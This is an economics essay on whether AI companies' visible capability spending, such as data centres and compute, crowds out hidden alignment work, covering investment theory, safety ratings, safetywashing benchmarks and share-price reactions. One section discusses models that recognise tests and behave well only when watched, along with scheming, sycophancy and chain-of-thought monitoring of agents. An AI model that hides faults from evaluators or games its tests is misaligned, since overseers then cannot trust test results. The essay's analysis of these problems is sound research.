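Economists often use capital expenditure as their example of visible investment, but a company may not report it until after the date at which its managers care about the share price. Dessaint, Foucault and Frésard (2023), in *The Horizon of Investors’ Information and Corporate Investment*, therefore treat it as hidden at that date. Investors in their model can't see the amount, but one of them has an imperfect forecast of the cash it will bring in. For a project that pays off only in the long run, and leaving out discounting, their formula gives

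investment as a share of first best = 1 − λ × (1 − F/2)

where F is the share of the variation in the project's cash flow that the forecast explains. F is halved because the informed investor trades cautiously to avoid giving away what he knows, so the price reflects only half of it.

With λ = 0.5 and no forecast, the manager invests half the first-best amount. A forecast that explains 40% of the variation raises this to 60%, and one that explains 60% raises it to 65%. If the forecast were public, the same two levels of accuracy would give 70% and 80%. A short horizon therefore does less harm when investors know more about the distant future.

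Dessaint and colleagues searched companies' regulatory filings from 1994 to 2015 for phrases such as "5-year strategic plan". They recorded how far ahead 3,925 companies planned and averaged the results by industry. Shipbuilders and mining companies had some of the longest plans, while banks and health services had some of the shortest. They also measured how well stock analysts' forecasts predicted actual earnings in each year. Forecasts for one to two years ahead explained about 60% of the variation in earnings, and forecasts for later years explained about 40%.

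Companies in industries with long plans invested relatively more after long-term forecasts improved, and those in industries with short plans did so after short-term forecasts improved. For a typical improvement in long-term forecasts, companies with three-year plans increased capital expenditure relative to those with one-year plans by about 11% of the usual year-to-year variation in a company's investment. This modest effect was stronger where managers were more concerned about the current share price, according to all eight measures of that concern, such as the chief executive's shareholding and the threat of a takeover. This is good evidence that λ affects capital expenditure, though it rests on only about two decades of annual changes in forecast quality. Other changes over the same years could have contributed, although the result held after controlling for economic growth, interest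 rates and market volatility.

The study also comes close to testing whether visibility matters. Long-term forecasts affected investment less in companies that told investors about their planned capital expenditure, announced their expansion plans or published their accounts sooner. So when investors learn about spending early, managers seem to depend less on forecasts of its results. But Dessaint and colleagues assume that managers have no private knowledge of a project's productivity, and under that assumption, managers in their model invest the optimal amount when investors can see the investment. Their test compares how strongly investment responds to forecasts, not its level, so a company that announced its plans could still have overspent.

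Dessaint and colleagues also looked at 10,735 purchases of private companies by listed ones. In industries where companies plan far ahead, the buyer's share price reacted more favourably to a purchase when long-term forecasts were more accurate. They conclude that better information led managers to make more valuable investments. It might also have helped investors recognise sooner the value of purchases that managers would have made anyway.

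Dessaint and colleagues found that hidden investment can also be too high. In one version of the model, the company divides a fixed budget between a short-term and a long-term project, and nobody outside the company can see how the manager divides it. If investors can forecast long-term cash flows well enough compared with short-term ones, the long-term project gets too much money. This can't happen with hidden investment in Bebchuk and Stole's model, because their investors learn nothing about the long-term project's results before they set the price. Overspending on a project therefore doesn't prove that outsiders could see the spending.

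### Listed and private companies

Private companies have no share price for managers to watch, so economists sometimes use them to represent the case where λ = 0. Dessaint and colleagues cite Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, who found that listed companies invest less than similar private ones. The gap was widest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news, which fits Stein's model well. If the main effect of a stock market listing were to encourage signalling through visible spending, listed companies should have invested more than private ones.

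The comparison depends on private companies investing roughly the right amount, which is not obvious. A founder who owns most of the shares may be as overconfident as Ustian was at Navistar, and has no outside shareholders who could stop him. Barzuza and Talley argue that pressure from short-term investors can restrain such overinvestment. They point to studies of activist hedge funds, which buy a stake in a company and push its managers to change course. The targeted companies cut both R&D and capital expenditure, but their return on assets rose and their research led to more patents and citations. If private companies overinvest because nobody restrains them, listed companies could invest less than private ones and still invest too much.

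## What can outsiders see of an AI company's spending and its results?

In the models, whether a manager overspends or underspends depends largely on what investors can see. To apply the models to an AI company, we need to know whether outsiders can see the amount of each kind of spending, its result, and the productivity (θ). The table gives rough answers for companies whose best AI models are closed, meaning that customers can use them but not download them.

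| Kind of spending | Is the amount visible? | Is the result visible? | Is the productivity visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres and chips | Yes at listed companies, roughly elsewhere | Mostly, as computing capacity | Only in part, and late |
| Training compute | Only inside a larger total | Yes, as what the model can do | Roughly at best |
| Capability research | No | Mostly, once a model comes out | No |
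| Published safety testing | No | Yes, as far as the company publishes it | Hardly |
| Alignment work | No | Hardly | No |

Data centres come close to the case in which theory predicts overinvestment. Alignment work is even less visible than the hidden investments in the earlier models. Sales training eventually shows up in profit, but successful alignment work may only prevent an accident.

### Chips, training runs and research

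Listed companies regularly publish their capital expenditure, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates the electrical power of the largest data centres. Power is a fair guide to how many chips a data centre can run, so outsiders can roughly estimate the spending even when the owner is a private company.

It is harder to find out what the chips are used for. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its accounts in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares on the stock market. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. About $2.38 billion of the 2026 spending went on serving customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* subtracts that sum, and at most $640 million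 for free users, to estimate that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. All these uses share a pool of compute, and Anthropic hasn't published how it divides the pool.

The $5.93 billion is a fair guide to capability spending, but it presumably includes alignment research too. If alignment took 10% of it, that would be $593 million in six months, and if it took 1%, $59 million. A company could make that 90% cut to alignment without changing the total, so an investor who saw only the total couldn't detect it.

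Outsiders can learn something about productivity from the accounts. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. This ratio differs from θ because it is an average over all of Anthropic's compute, and the company links the rise to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. The overinvestment model depends on what the next purchase will earn. Still, investors who can follow this ratio know more than the investors in the model, which should weaken a manager's reason to overspend.

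For a single model, outsiders can sometimes work out the training compute from a rule of thumb:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used this rule and published figures to calculate the training compute of 21 of 26 chat models. The rule works for open models because their developers often publish both numbers. Companies with closed models generally publish neither, so an estimate for one of their 2026 models has to rely on indirect evidence such as spending. Anthropic's half-year total is a poor basis for such an estimate because it covers every model in training then, as well as experiments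 that never became a product.

The results of capability research are much easier to see. Anyone with access to a new model can test it on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and customers soon find out whether it writes better code than the last one. But outsiders can't tell from a high score whether the company got it through a new idea or by using ten times as many chips.

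### Safety staff and safety budgets

AI companies publish a lot about their safety work but little about what it costs. The best-known exception is OpenAI's 2023 pledge of computing power for alignment. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce risks from advanced technology, asked nine companies about their safety teams in a survey for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It asked them to give the approximate number of full-time technical staff on each team and to distinguish immediate product safety from longer-term research.

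Five companies answered the survey, but only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a headcount in the published answers. It reported more than ten people working on immediate product safety, such as blocking jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules). OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects without saying how many people were in them, and Anthropic linked to its teams' web pages.

OpenAI's non-profit foundation has committed $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", and in March 2026 it promised to invest at least $1 billion of that within a year. Resilience includes independent testing and industry standards as well as safety research. Outsiders can therefore learn very little from the sum about alignment work inside the company, the part that would have to compete with capability research for chips and staff.

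### What a rating can check

The Future of Life Institute used the survey and public documents to assess the companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven experts graded the evidence, which ran up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with an average of 2.66 on a scale where an A+ is worth 4.3, and the French company Mistral came last with 0.33. No company got more than a D+ in existential safety, the domain closest to alignment.

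The institute acknowledges that these grades have limits. It can't verify what companies tell it, so it has to assume that their official reports are true. It can't assess their spending on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it. It also chose indicators for which evidence exists, and it accepts that this may undervalue things that are hard to measure, such as safety culture.

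That choice affects what a company can gain from its safety work. Half of the ten indicators for information sharing concern voluntary codes, public statements and questionnaires. The indicator for technical research tracks what companies publish. A company that solved a hard alignment problem without publishing the solution would get little credit, while a rival might get some for papers on an idea that failed. The overall grade is a simple average of the six domains, so Anthropic's B+ for information sharing can make up for its D+ for existential safety.

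A low grade is also ambiguous. Mistral objected that the framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to an AFP report in NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The objection is partly right. Mistral lets users download its models, so outsiders can test them without asking the company, and in that respect its results are more visible than Anthropic's. But Mistral didn't answer the survey, and its models also did badly on safety benchmarks, which don't depend on how much a company chooses to disclose.

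Outsiders can check a company's written promises most easily. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes this as a sign that the voluntary safety system is eroding before governments have put a lasting alternative in place. Reviewers could spot the retreat by comparing two versions of a public document, but they could not have seen whether a company would have kept its original promise, which was easy to make and proved easy to withdraw.

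Independent testing could fill some of these gaps, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. They also found that Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer their outside testers payment, which gives even honest testers a reason to want the next contract. Testing can also happen too late or too early. OpenAI indicated that its own staff had been using the model widely for some time before outside testing was complete. Google DeepMind made what it called very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the safety tests and the release, and didn't mention them in its summary of the model.

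### Why good behaviour is weak evidence

If a company opened its books completely, an auditor could check what it had spent on alignment from payroll records and chip logs. To check whether the spending had worked, she would have to know how the model behaves in situations nobody has tested, including some in which it could achieve its goals by deceiving people.

One obstacle is that failures may be rare. If a model gets through 10,000 independent tests without a fault, testers can be 95% confident that it fails less than about three times in 10,000. At ten million uses a day, that rate could still mean 3,000 failures a day. Testers would need 30 million clean results to bring the limit down to one a day, and the tests would have to resemble real use.

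A model may also recognise a test and behave well only because it is being tested, a problem that running more tests doesn't solve. Researchers use "situational awareness" to mean a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, including whether it is being tested. Test scenarios often contain clues that they are tests, such as an invented company or a suspiciously convenient chance to misbehave. Even without a plan to deceive anyone, a model may have learned to behave well in situations that look like tests if its training rewarded good behaviour mainly in those.

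Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault, and that a set of tests would expose the fault 90% of the time if the model mistook them for real use. A clean result would then lower the chance to about 2%. But if the model recognises the tests 80% of the time and behaves well whenever it does, they expose the fault only 18% of the time, and a clean result lowers the chance only to 17%. Ten more tests of the same kind would hardly help, because a model that recognises one probably recognises the others.

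More capable models are probably better at recognising tests. If so, capability spending makes the results of alignment work harder to see, even if it takes no money or staff away from that work. The most sophisticated tests would also be used on the models that are hardest to test. One of the institute's reviewers praised Anthropic's evaluations of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developers didn't intend, but a model capable of scheming is also the kind most likely to notice that it is being tested.

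Volkswagen's diesel cars caused a similar problem until 2015. Their software detected laboratory emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust properly only during them, and researchers discovered the difference by measuring emissions on the road. The equivalent for AI is to monitor models in real use. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it monitors the coding agents its own staff use. A second model reads the full record of each agent's work, including its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting), and alerts staff to anything that seems to conflict with what the user wanted.

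Monitoring agents during real work gives better evidence than a laboratory test. However, an agent may also learn that another model is watching, and the institute's panel heard doubts about whether a chain of thought reveals a model's actual reasoning. The larger problem for investors and regulators is that they don't have OpenAI's records. A company can learn a good deal from monitoring about whether its alignment work is succeeding, but this doesn't make it any easier for outsiders to judge.

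### Safety scores that measure capability

Even a company's published safety results may come from something other than safety work. Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability improvements as safety progress, and they devised a way to identify which benchmarks allow it.

They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. From these they calculated the single scale along which the models differed most, and used each model's position on it as its capability score. This scale accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

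| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in research on supervising very capable models | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33.2% |
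| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% in the same analysis, so the top four safety benchmarks in the table tracked general capability at least as closely as ordinary capability tests did on average. Correlations with training compute were similar, at 81.6% for ETHICS and 83.1% for TruthfulQA. A company that trained a larger model and spent nothing extra on safety could expect better scores on both, and could truthfully advertise them.

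The scores still have some value. A model that repeats fewer medical myths is safer for its users, whatever the reason for the improvement. The complaint is that users would have got this improvement anyway, so it isn't evidence of separate safety work. The Brier score, which is meant to show whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, can fairly compare two techniques on the same model. Across different chat models, though, it had a 95.5% correlation with plain accuracy, so it mostly measured how much each model got right. Ren and colleagues pointed out that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, because a badly designed test may measure nothing in particular.

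They suggested, cautiously, that scores on tests of what a model knows about ethics tend to correlate with capability, while scores on tests of how it tends to behave may not. They didn't trust such distinctions without measurement, and recommended that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. The models they tested, which included Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, are now old, so the percentages are out of date, but the method would work just as well on current models.

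In 2026, "safety-washing" was again among the criticisms in the Future of Life Institute's index. The term had a slightly different meaning there, that companies promote their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences are marginal for the largest risks. Benchmarks still supply four of the nine indicators for current harms. One set comes from the Center for AI Safety, where most of the *Safetywashing* researchers worked, and it includes tests of honesty under pressure and restraint in ethical scenarios, which are closer to behaviour than to knowledge. Reviewers nevertheless warned that a good benchmark score shows little more than basic functionality, and that companies with strong scores have also faced lawsuits over serious harm to users.

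### Work that displays well

The head of a safety department with a fixed budget faces much the same choice as the manager who divides money between machines and training. She can pay for tests, reports and published frameworks, which outsiders can count, or for research into whether a model's good behaviour will last, which may produce no visible results for years. If her superiors care about how the company looks to investors, customers or regulators, the theory predicts that she will spend too much on the work outsiders can count.

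What companies disclose is consistent with a bias toward visible projects, but it doesn't prove one. Companies can show off their work on blocking jailbreaks, but that work also makes a product easier to sell. Five companies published or updated their safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union, so they may have been obeying the law rather than trying to impress anyone. No company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship models in the index. These trials test whether people with a model's help are better at causing harm than people without it. If visibility were all that mattered, some company would probably have run one, because the result is easy to display. But the trials are expensive and may produce an unwelcome answer, which suggests that companies favour visible work that is cheap and likely to flatter them.

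The bias also needs an audience that rewards safety, and it isn't clear that investors do. Four of the nine companies didn't answer the survey. On the cover of its *Form S-1* (2026), Anthropic tells prospective shareholders that it must balance their financial interests against the responsible development of AI. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that in the rest of the document Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wants to sound as normal as possible. This is only one commentator's reading, but if he is right, Anthropic doesn't expect a display of expensive safety work to raise its share price, and any pressure to produce one comes from customers, regulators or its own staff.

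The staff numbers that the Future of Life Institute asked for would help to show whether companies' safety budgets lean towards work they can display. With several years of figures for product safety and longer-term research, a researcher could check whether the balance shifted when a new law or rating gave more weight to published tests. Until companies provide these figures, the idea that budgets lean this way is a reasonable prediction with little direct evidence.

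A good reply to this is that published tests find real faults. The sycophancy benchmark showed in 2024 that more capable chat models were more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. In 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update to its GPT-4o model because it was too flattering. Tests can also change what a company does before a release. NDTV reported that Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in widely used software, and that because of these abilities Anthropic released it only to a handful of trusted organisations in April 2026.

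These examples are more convincing than a page of good scores because a failed test is much stronger evidence than a passed one. In the example with the hidden fault, a clean result hardly changed the outsider's mind once the model could recognise tests, but a single clear failure would have settled the question, however often the model recognised tests. Companies also have little reason to invent faults in their own products, so outsiders can usually believe the bad news they publish.

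Testing and alignment research are partly complements, because researchers can't repair a fault that nobody has found. A safety department that cut its testing to pay for deeper research might leave its researchers with less to work on. But one of the institute's reviewers objected that "detection is not prevention". A repair is also harder to show than the original fault. The company can report that its model now passes a test it used to fail, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the model has improved or has learned to recognise the test.

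## Is spending on AI compute partly a signal to investors?

If AI companies build data centres partly to impress investors, managers with a higher λ should spend more, and a company's shares should rise when it announces more spending than investors expected. Both effects should fade as investors learn what the data centres earn, because they will rely less on the size of the budget to judge productivity (θ).

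### What the companies spend

Alphabet (which owns Google), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent $496.7 billion on property and equipment in the first nine months of 2026, nearly twice the $257.4 billion they spent in the same months of 2025, according to a Turkish article, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. This was almost all of the $498 billion in cash their businesses generated. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts spending by the five largest US technology firms at $380 billion for all of 2025.

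The table's figures are in billions of dollars. The nine-month figures come from the Turkish article, and the rest come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The growth rates in *Follow the CAPEX* imply the 2025 figures.

| Company | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | First nine months of 2026 | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
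| Amazon | 36 | 79 | 176 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 24 | 51 | 132 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 35 | 45 | 106 | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 19 | 35 | 83 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | 114 | 210 | 497 | 640 or more | 720–740 |

Fitzgerald's own total for the nine months is over $515 billion, probably because he includes equipment that companies lease on terms close to a purchase. He expects the four companies to spend about $1 trillion in 2027.

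Anthropic has nearly $900 billion of computing commitments with partners that include Amazon and Google, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). That is about 27 times its revenue for the first nine months of 2026, which was $33.2 billion according to Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026). OpenAI is still private and publishes less. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November 2025 that it had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Some of this presumably appears in Microsoft's accounts. Particle.news' *Alphabet Lifts 2026 AI Capex to $180–$190 Billion* reported in April 2026 that Microsoft had a $627 billion backlog of signed contracts and a tie to OpenAI of nearly 45%. If that percentage refers to the backlog, OpenAI's share is about $280 billion. These commitments overlap with the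 figures in the table, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft build data centres that the two developers will use.

### How share prices have reacted

The best-documented investor reaction came in July 2026, when Alphabet raised its planned capital expenditure for the year from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion. According to Axios' *What worried investors about Alphabet* (2026), analysts had expected $187.1 billion, about $13 billion below the middle of the new range. Spending in the quarter just ended was almost exactly what they had forecast (SiliconANGLE, 2026), so the surprise was in the plan. The shares fell by more than 7% the next day, their worst day in over a year, even though cloud revenue had grown by 82%, far more than analysts expected. An investment manager quoted in *Big Tech earnings slam into a market in revolt over AI spending* (Wittenstein and Vlastelica, 2026) said that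 investors' attitude to capital expenditure had been "the more the better" but had now reversed.

The fall in Alphabet's share price was too large to be explained by the extra $13 billion of spending alone. Alphabet was worth several trillion dollars, so the fall cut its value by more than $200 billion, at least 15 times what it would have lost by wasting all $13 billion. Investors had probably changed their minds about something bigger, such as how much Alphabet would spend in later years or what the whole programme would earn. Alphabet also reported negative free cash flow for the first time since it listed in 2004, meaning its capital expenditure exceeded the cash its business brought in. Axios found no clear reason for the fall and offered only guesses.

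The table compares this with other announcements. The April 2026 price move comes from Particle.news, an aggregator, and the July 2025 one comes from AllMind, which summarises news by machine, so both are less reliable than the rest. The October 2026 price moves come from EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026), Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026), and LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

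| Date | Company | Change in the year's plan ($ billion) | Share price | What else it announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Alphabet | 75 to 85 | Down about 2.5%, perhaps only at first | Revenue and profit above forecasts |
| April 2026 | Alphabet | 175–185 to 180–190 | Up about 10% | Cloud revenue up 63%; more spending in 2027 |
| July 2026 | Alphabet | 180–190 to 195–205 | Down more than 7% | Cloud revenue up 82%; free cash flow negative |
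| October 2026 | Alphabet | None, but a significant increase in 2027 | Down 12.6% | Revenue and profit below forecasts; search growth slower; cloud revenue doubled |
| October 2026 | Microsoft | 175 to 170 | Up about 4% at first, then little changed | Revenue and profit above forecasts; cloud revenue up 48% |
| October 2026 | Amazon | None, but more in 2027 | Down about 7% at first | Revenue and profit below forecasts; free cash flow negative |
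| October 2026 | Meta | 130–145 to 135–145 | Down, but less than Alphabet | Its Muse model takes a lot of computing to run |

Shares rose after only one of the four increases in planned spending, and in that case investors also learned that Google's cloud business had tripled its operating profit. Meta raised its plan in April too, and its shares fell. The February 2026 announcements, which aren't in the table, gave investors "sticker shock", according to LPL Research's *Hyperscalers Plan to Live Up to Their Name* (2026). Early price moves can also be misleading. Alphabet's shares were down only about 2% in late trading on the evening of its July results, and Microsoft's early gain in October had mostly gone by the end of the next session.

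A more systematic test is *AI capex guidance and stock returns*, a bachelor's thesis from Aalto University in Finland that covers the quarterly announcements of five very large US technology companies from 2019 to 2025. After allowing for earnings surprises, it finds that raising a spending plan had no robust effect on a company's share price. When a company cut its plan, its shares did better than when the plan was flat or unclear. Analysts' profit forecasts explain little of that gain, so investors mostly valued the same expected earnings more highly.

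This is evidence against the signalling account, but it isn't strong. Five companies over seven years make at most 140 announcements, and news about the industry moves all five share prices at once. The thesis also sorts announcements by whether planned spending rose or fell, not by whether investors were surprised. An increase that everyone expected shouldn't move the price even if investors read spending as a signal.

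Investors seem to respond to what the spending produces. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) looks at 29 releases of leading AI models and finds that the shares most exposed to AI beat the least exposed ones in the days around each release. Investors can learn something about productivity from a good new model without having to infer it from a budget, which should make the spending a weaker signal.

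### What a fall in price can refute

A share price can fall on the day a company announces more spending even if the extra spending itself raises the price. In the production-line example with λ = 1, a company that investors expect to build 12 lines is worth $48 million before it starts. Suppose it announces 13 lines, and investors learn on the same day that every line will earn 10% less after the sale than they thought, which lowers the project's total return by 5%. If they still assume 1.5 lines per unit of productivity, they now value the project at about $45 million, a fall of 6%. If the company had announced only 12 lines, they would have valued it at $38.4 million, a fall of 20%. The extra line made the fall smaller, but anyone looking only at that day's price change would conclude that it lowered the price.

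Alphabet may have been in this situation in October 2026, since weak search advertising was itself bad news. July fits less well because the business news was mostly good and the negative cash flow resulted largely from the spending.

A fall in the share price can also mean that spending no longer works as a signal. Once investors know θ, they value an extra data centre at what it will earn minus what it costs. If a company has already passed the first-best amount, each extra data centre lowers the company's value, so announcing more spending should lower the share price. The July fall is therefore good evidence that investors no longer took higher spending by Alphabet as a sign of high productivity. It doesn't show that Alphabet was spending the right amount, or that its earlier plans weren't partly meant to impress investors.

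The companies' later behaviour is stronger evidence against signalling. A manager who spends to lift the share price should stop when spending lowers it, yet three months after the July fall Alphabet told investors to expect a significant increase in spending in 2027. Contracts partly explain why it kept spending, since it had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September. Its managers may also have thought that cutting back would hurt the share price more. CNA's *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* reported that investors feared both overspending and falling behind rivals by spending too little. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) notes, for example, that Apple's shares dropped in June 2025 after it announced AI features that investors found underwhelming. But by July 2026 investors seemed to like Apple's low spending, and its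 shares rose 15% that month.

### Do managers with a higher price weight spend more?

No study has measured λ at these companies and compared it with their AI spending. There are signs that λ has risen at Alphabet. Companies that sell new shares have more reason to care about the share price, and Alphabet raised $12.4 billion this way in the third quarter of 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*. Alphabet and Meta had also stopped buying back their own shares, after spending over $66 billion between them on buybacks in the first nine months of 2025. But the new shares came to only about 0.3% of Alphabet's value, and the spending probably raised λ, rather than the reverse. Alphabet needs outside money because it spends so much, so λ and spending would rise together even without signalling.

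Meta does not fit the theory well. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls a majority of the votes, so no one can take over the company against his will, and he has less reason than most chief executives to worry about a low share price. Meta still plans to spend at least $135 billion in 2026. It also has a 20% share in data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that should cost $41 billion, and it will lease them from 2028 and 2029. Other investors therefore account for about $33 billion of the construction. A company that wanted to show investors as much spending as possible would be unlikely to choose this arrangement, although investors know about the projects anyway.

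### What executives say, and what else could explain the spending

Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told analysts in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that the risk was higher on the other side. Both statements can be explained without signalling. *The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026) argues that every large firm does best by investing heavily whatever its rivals do, because falling behind threatens its existence and overinvesting costs only money. A manager with λ = 0 would reason the same way.

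*The AI investment race* (2026), a Bank for International Settlements working paper, estimates how much such a race adds by modelling companies competing for a few dominant positions. In the model, fitted to company accounts and disclosed deals, investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level, meaning the level that would be best for society, and about three times that level where demand responds less to price. Each company may still be investing the amount that maximises its own long-run value, given what its rivals do, in which case it isn't overinvesting in the sense used for signalling. By coincidence, the production-line company with λ = 1 also builds 1.5 times the first-best amount, so even an exact measure of overspending couldn't show which mechanism had caused it.

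Microsoft says it is spending to meet demand. "We still have demand that exceeds supply," its finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October 2026. Outsiders can partly check this against the growth of its cloud revenue. They can also see that Microsoft cut its plan because suppliers were late, which suggests that it would have used the capacity. S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) also found in March that demand for AI capacity exceeded supply, though analysts couldn't yet connect the spending to appreciable returns. Demand is the strongest of the rival explanations for the three companies that sell cloud computing. But demand may exceed supply at prices that don't cover a company's costs, and some of it comes from AI developers in which the cloud companies have invested. Demand from outside customers also explains less of the spending at Meta, which uses its computing power mainly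 for its own models and social networks.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity" in October 2026. He said that Amazon's cloud business could grow by more than 40% in each of the next two years and reach a trillion dollars of yearly revenue within five to ten. If he believes this, he would invest heavily even if no one could see the spending. He may be too optimistic, but we can't tell from his statement, because an overconfident manager would say the same thing as a well-informed one. Investors sold the shares anyway, which is consistent with their giving little weight to a claim he could make whether or not it was true.

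Later earnings will separate sound forecasts from optimism. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (2026) points out that capital expenditure can be partly defensive and still destroy value, and gives a simple condition for it to pay:

yearly AI revenue ≥ capital expenditure / L + running costs + r × capital invested

Here L is the number of years the equipment lasts and r is the return that investors require. Alphabet says that about 65% of its technical investment in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which last six years, and 35% on data centres, which last seven to 40 years. Suppose it spends $200 billion in the same proportion, the buildings last 20 years and r is 10%. It then needs to earn about $45 billion a year on top of running costs, or about $67 billion if the servers are out of date after three years. Google Cloud's operating profit was running at about $44 billion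 a year in the third quarter of 2026, but that came from earlier investments. An investor who can't tell whether servers will last three years or six doesn't know θ very well, which leaves some room for signalling.

Wachter and Wachter work backwards from spending to the expectations that would justify it. They calculate that investment on this scale implies managers expect a boom that multiplies productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. The method assumes that managers invest the amount their expectations justify. It would give θ = 15 for the production-line company, which has θ = 10 but builds 15 lines to impress investors. If signalling inflates AI spending, the method overstates what managers expect from AI in the same way.

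### Whose spending the evidence describes

Most of this evidence comes from companies that aren't the ones best known for alignment research. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are known mainly for other things, though Alphabet is a partial exception because it owns Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic have so far had no daily share price that could react to their plans. Even if Amazon overspent on data centres to please its shareholders, that wouldn't mean anyone at Anthropic had neglected alignment, because the people who set Amazon's budget don't decide what Anthropic's researchers work on.

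The gap has begun to narrow because Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, closing its first day 17% above the offer price, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. Anthropic sold about 5% of itself in the listing. Like Alphabet's new shares, this sale and Anthropic's earlier funding rounds have probably raised λ at the company. The same applies to OpenAI, which Wall Street expects to list next.

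Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised on the day of the listing to take as long as necessary to train and release models, and not to bend to business pressure. Investors will be able to compare that promise with what the company spends, but capital expenditure may be a poor measure because Anthropic gets much of its computing power from other companies. A change of pace would show up first in its compute costs and in the $900 billion of commitments.

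Some of Anthropic's new shareholders also sell chips or computing power, so they may welcome higher spending on compute regardless of what it indicates about productivity. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google and Microsoft were among the companies that bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private sale alongside the listing.

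## Does visible capability spending crowd out alignment work?

The claim that it does depends on four premises:

1. The people who run AI companies care what outsiders think of the company today.
2. Outsiders can't see how much alignment work a company does or how well it succeeds.
3. Alignment work competes with capability work for compute, researchers or time.
4. Alignment work is not a strong enough complement of capability work to rise along with it.

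The first two could explain why a company does too little alignment work, just as the manager who cared only about the share price ran five training courses when ten were best. But neither makes capability spending the cause. It is the cause only if the two kinds of work compete and alignment loses more from competing than it gains from being useful to capability.

### Outside opinion and hidden work

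Anthropic's stock market listing gives its leaders an obvious reason to care about outside opinion. The listing raised a record $81 billion, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company's market value reached $2 trillion on the first day and had settled at around $1.3 trillion by the end of November, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

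It is less clear what outsiders reward. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened. If investors were rewarding the delay, a manager with a high λ has a reason to do more for safety, at least where investors can see it.

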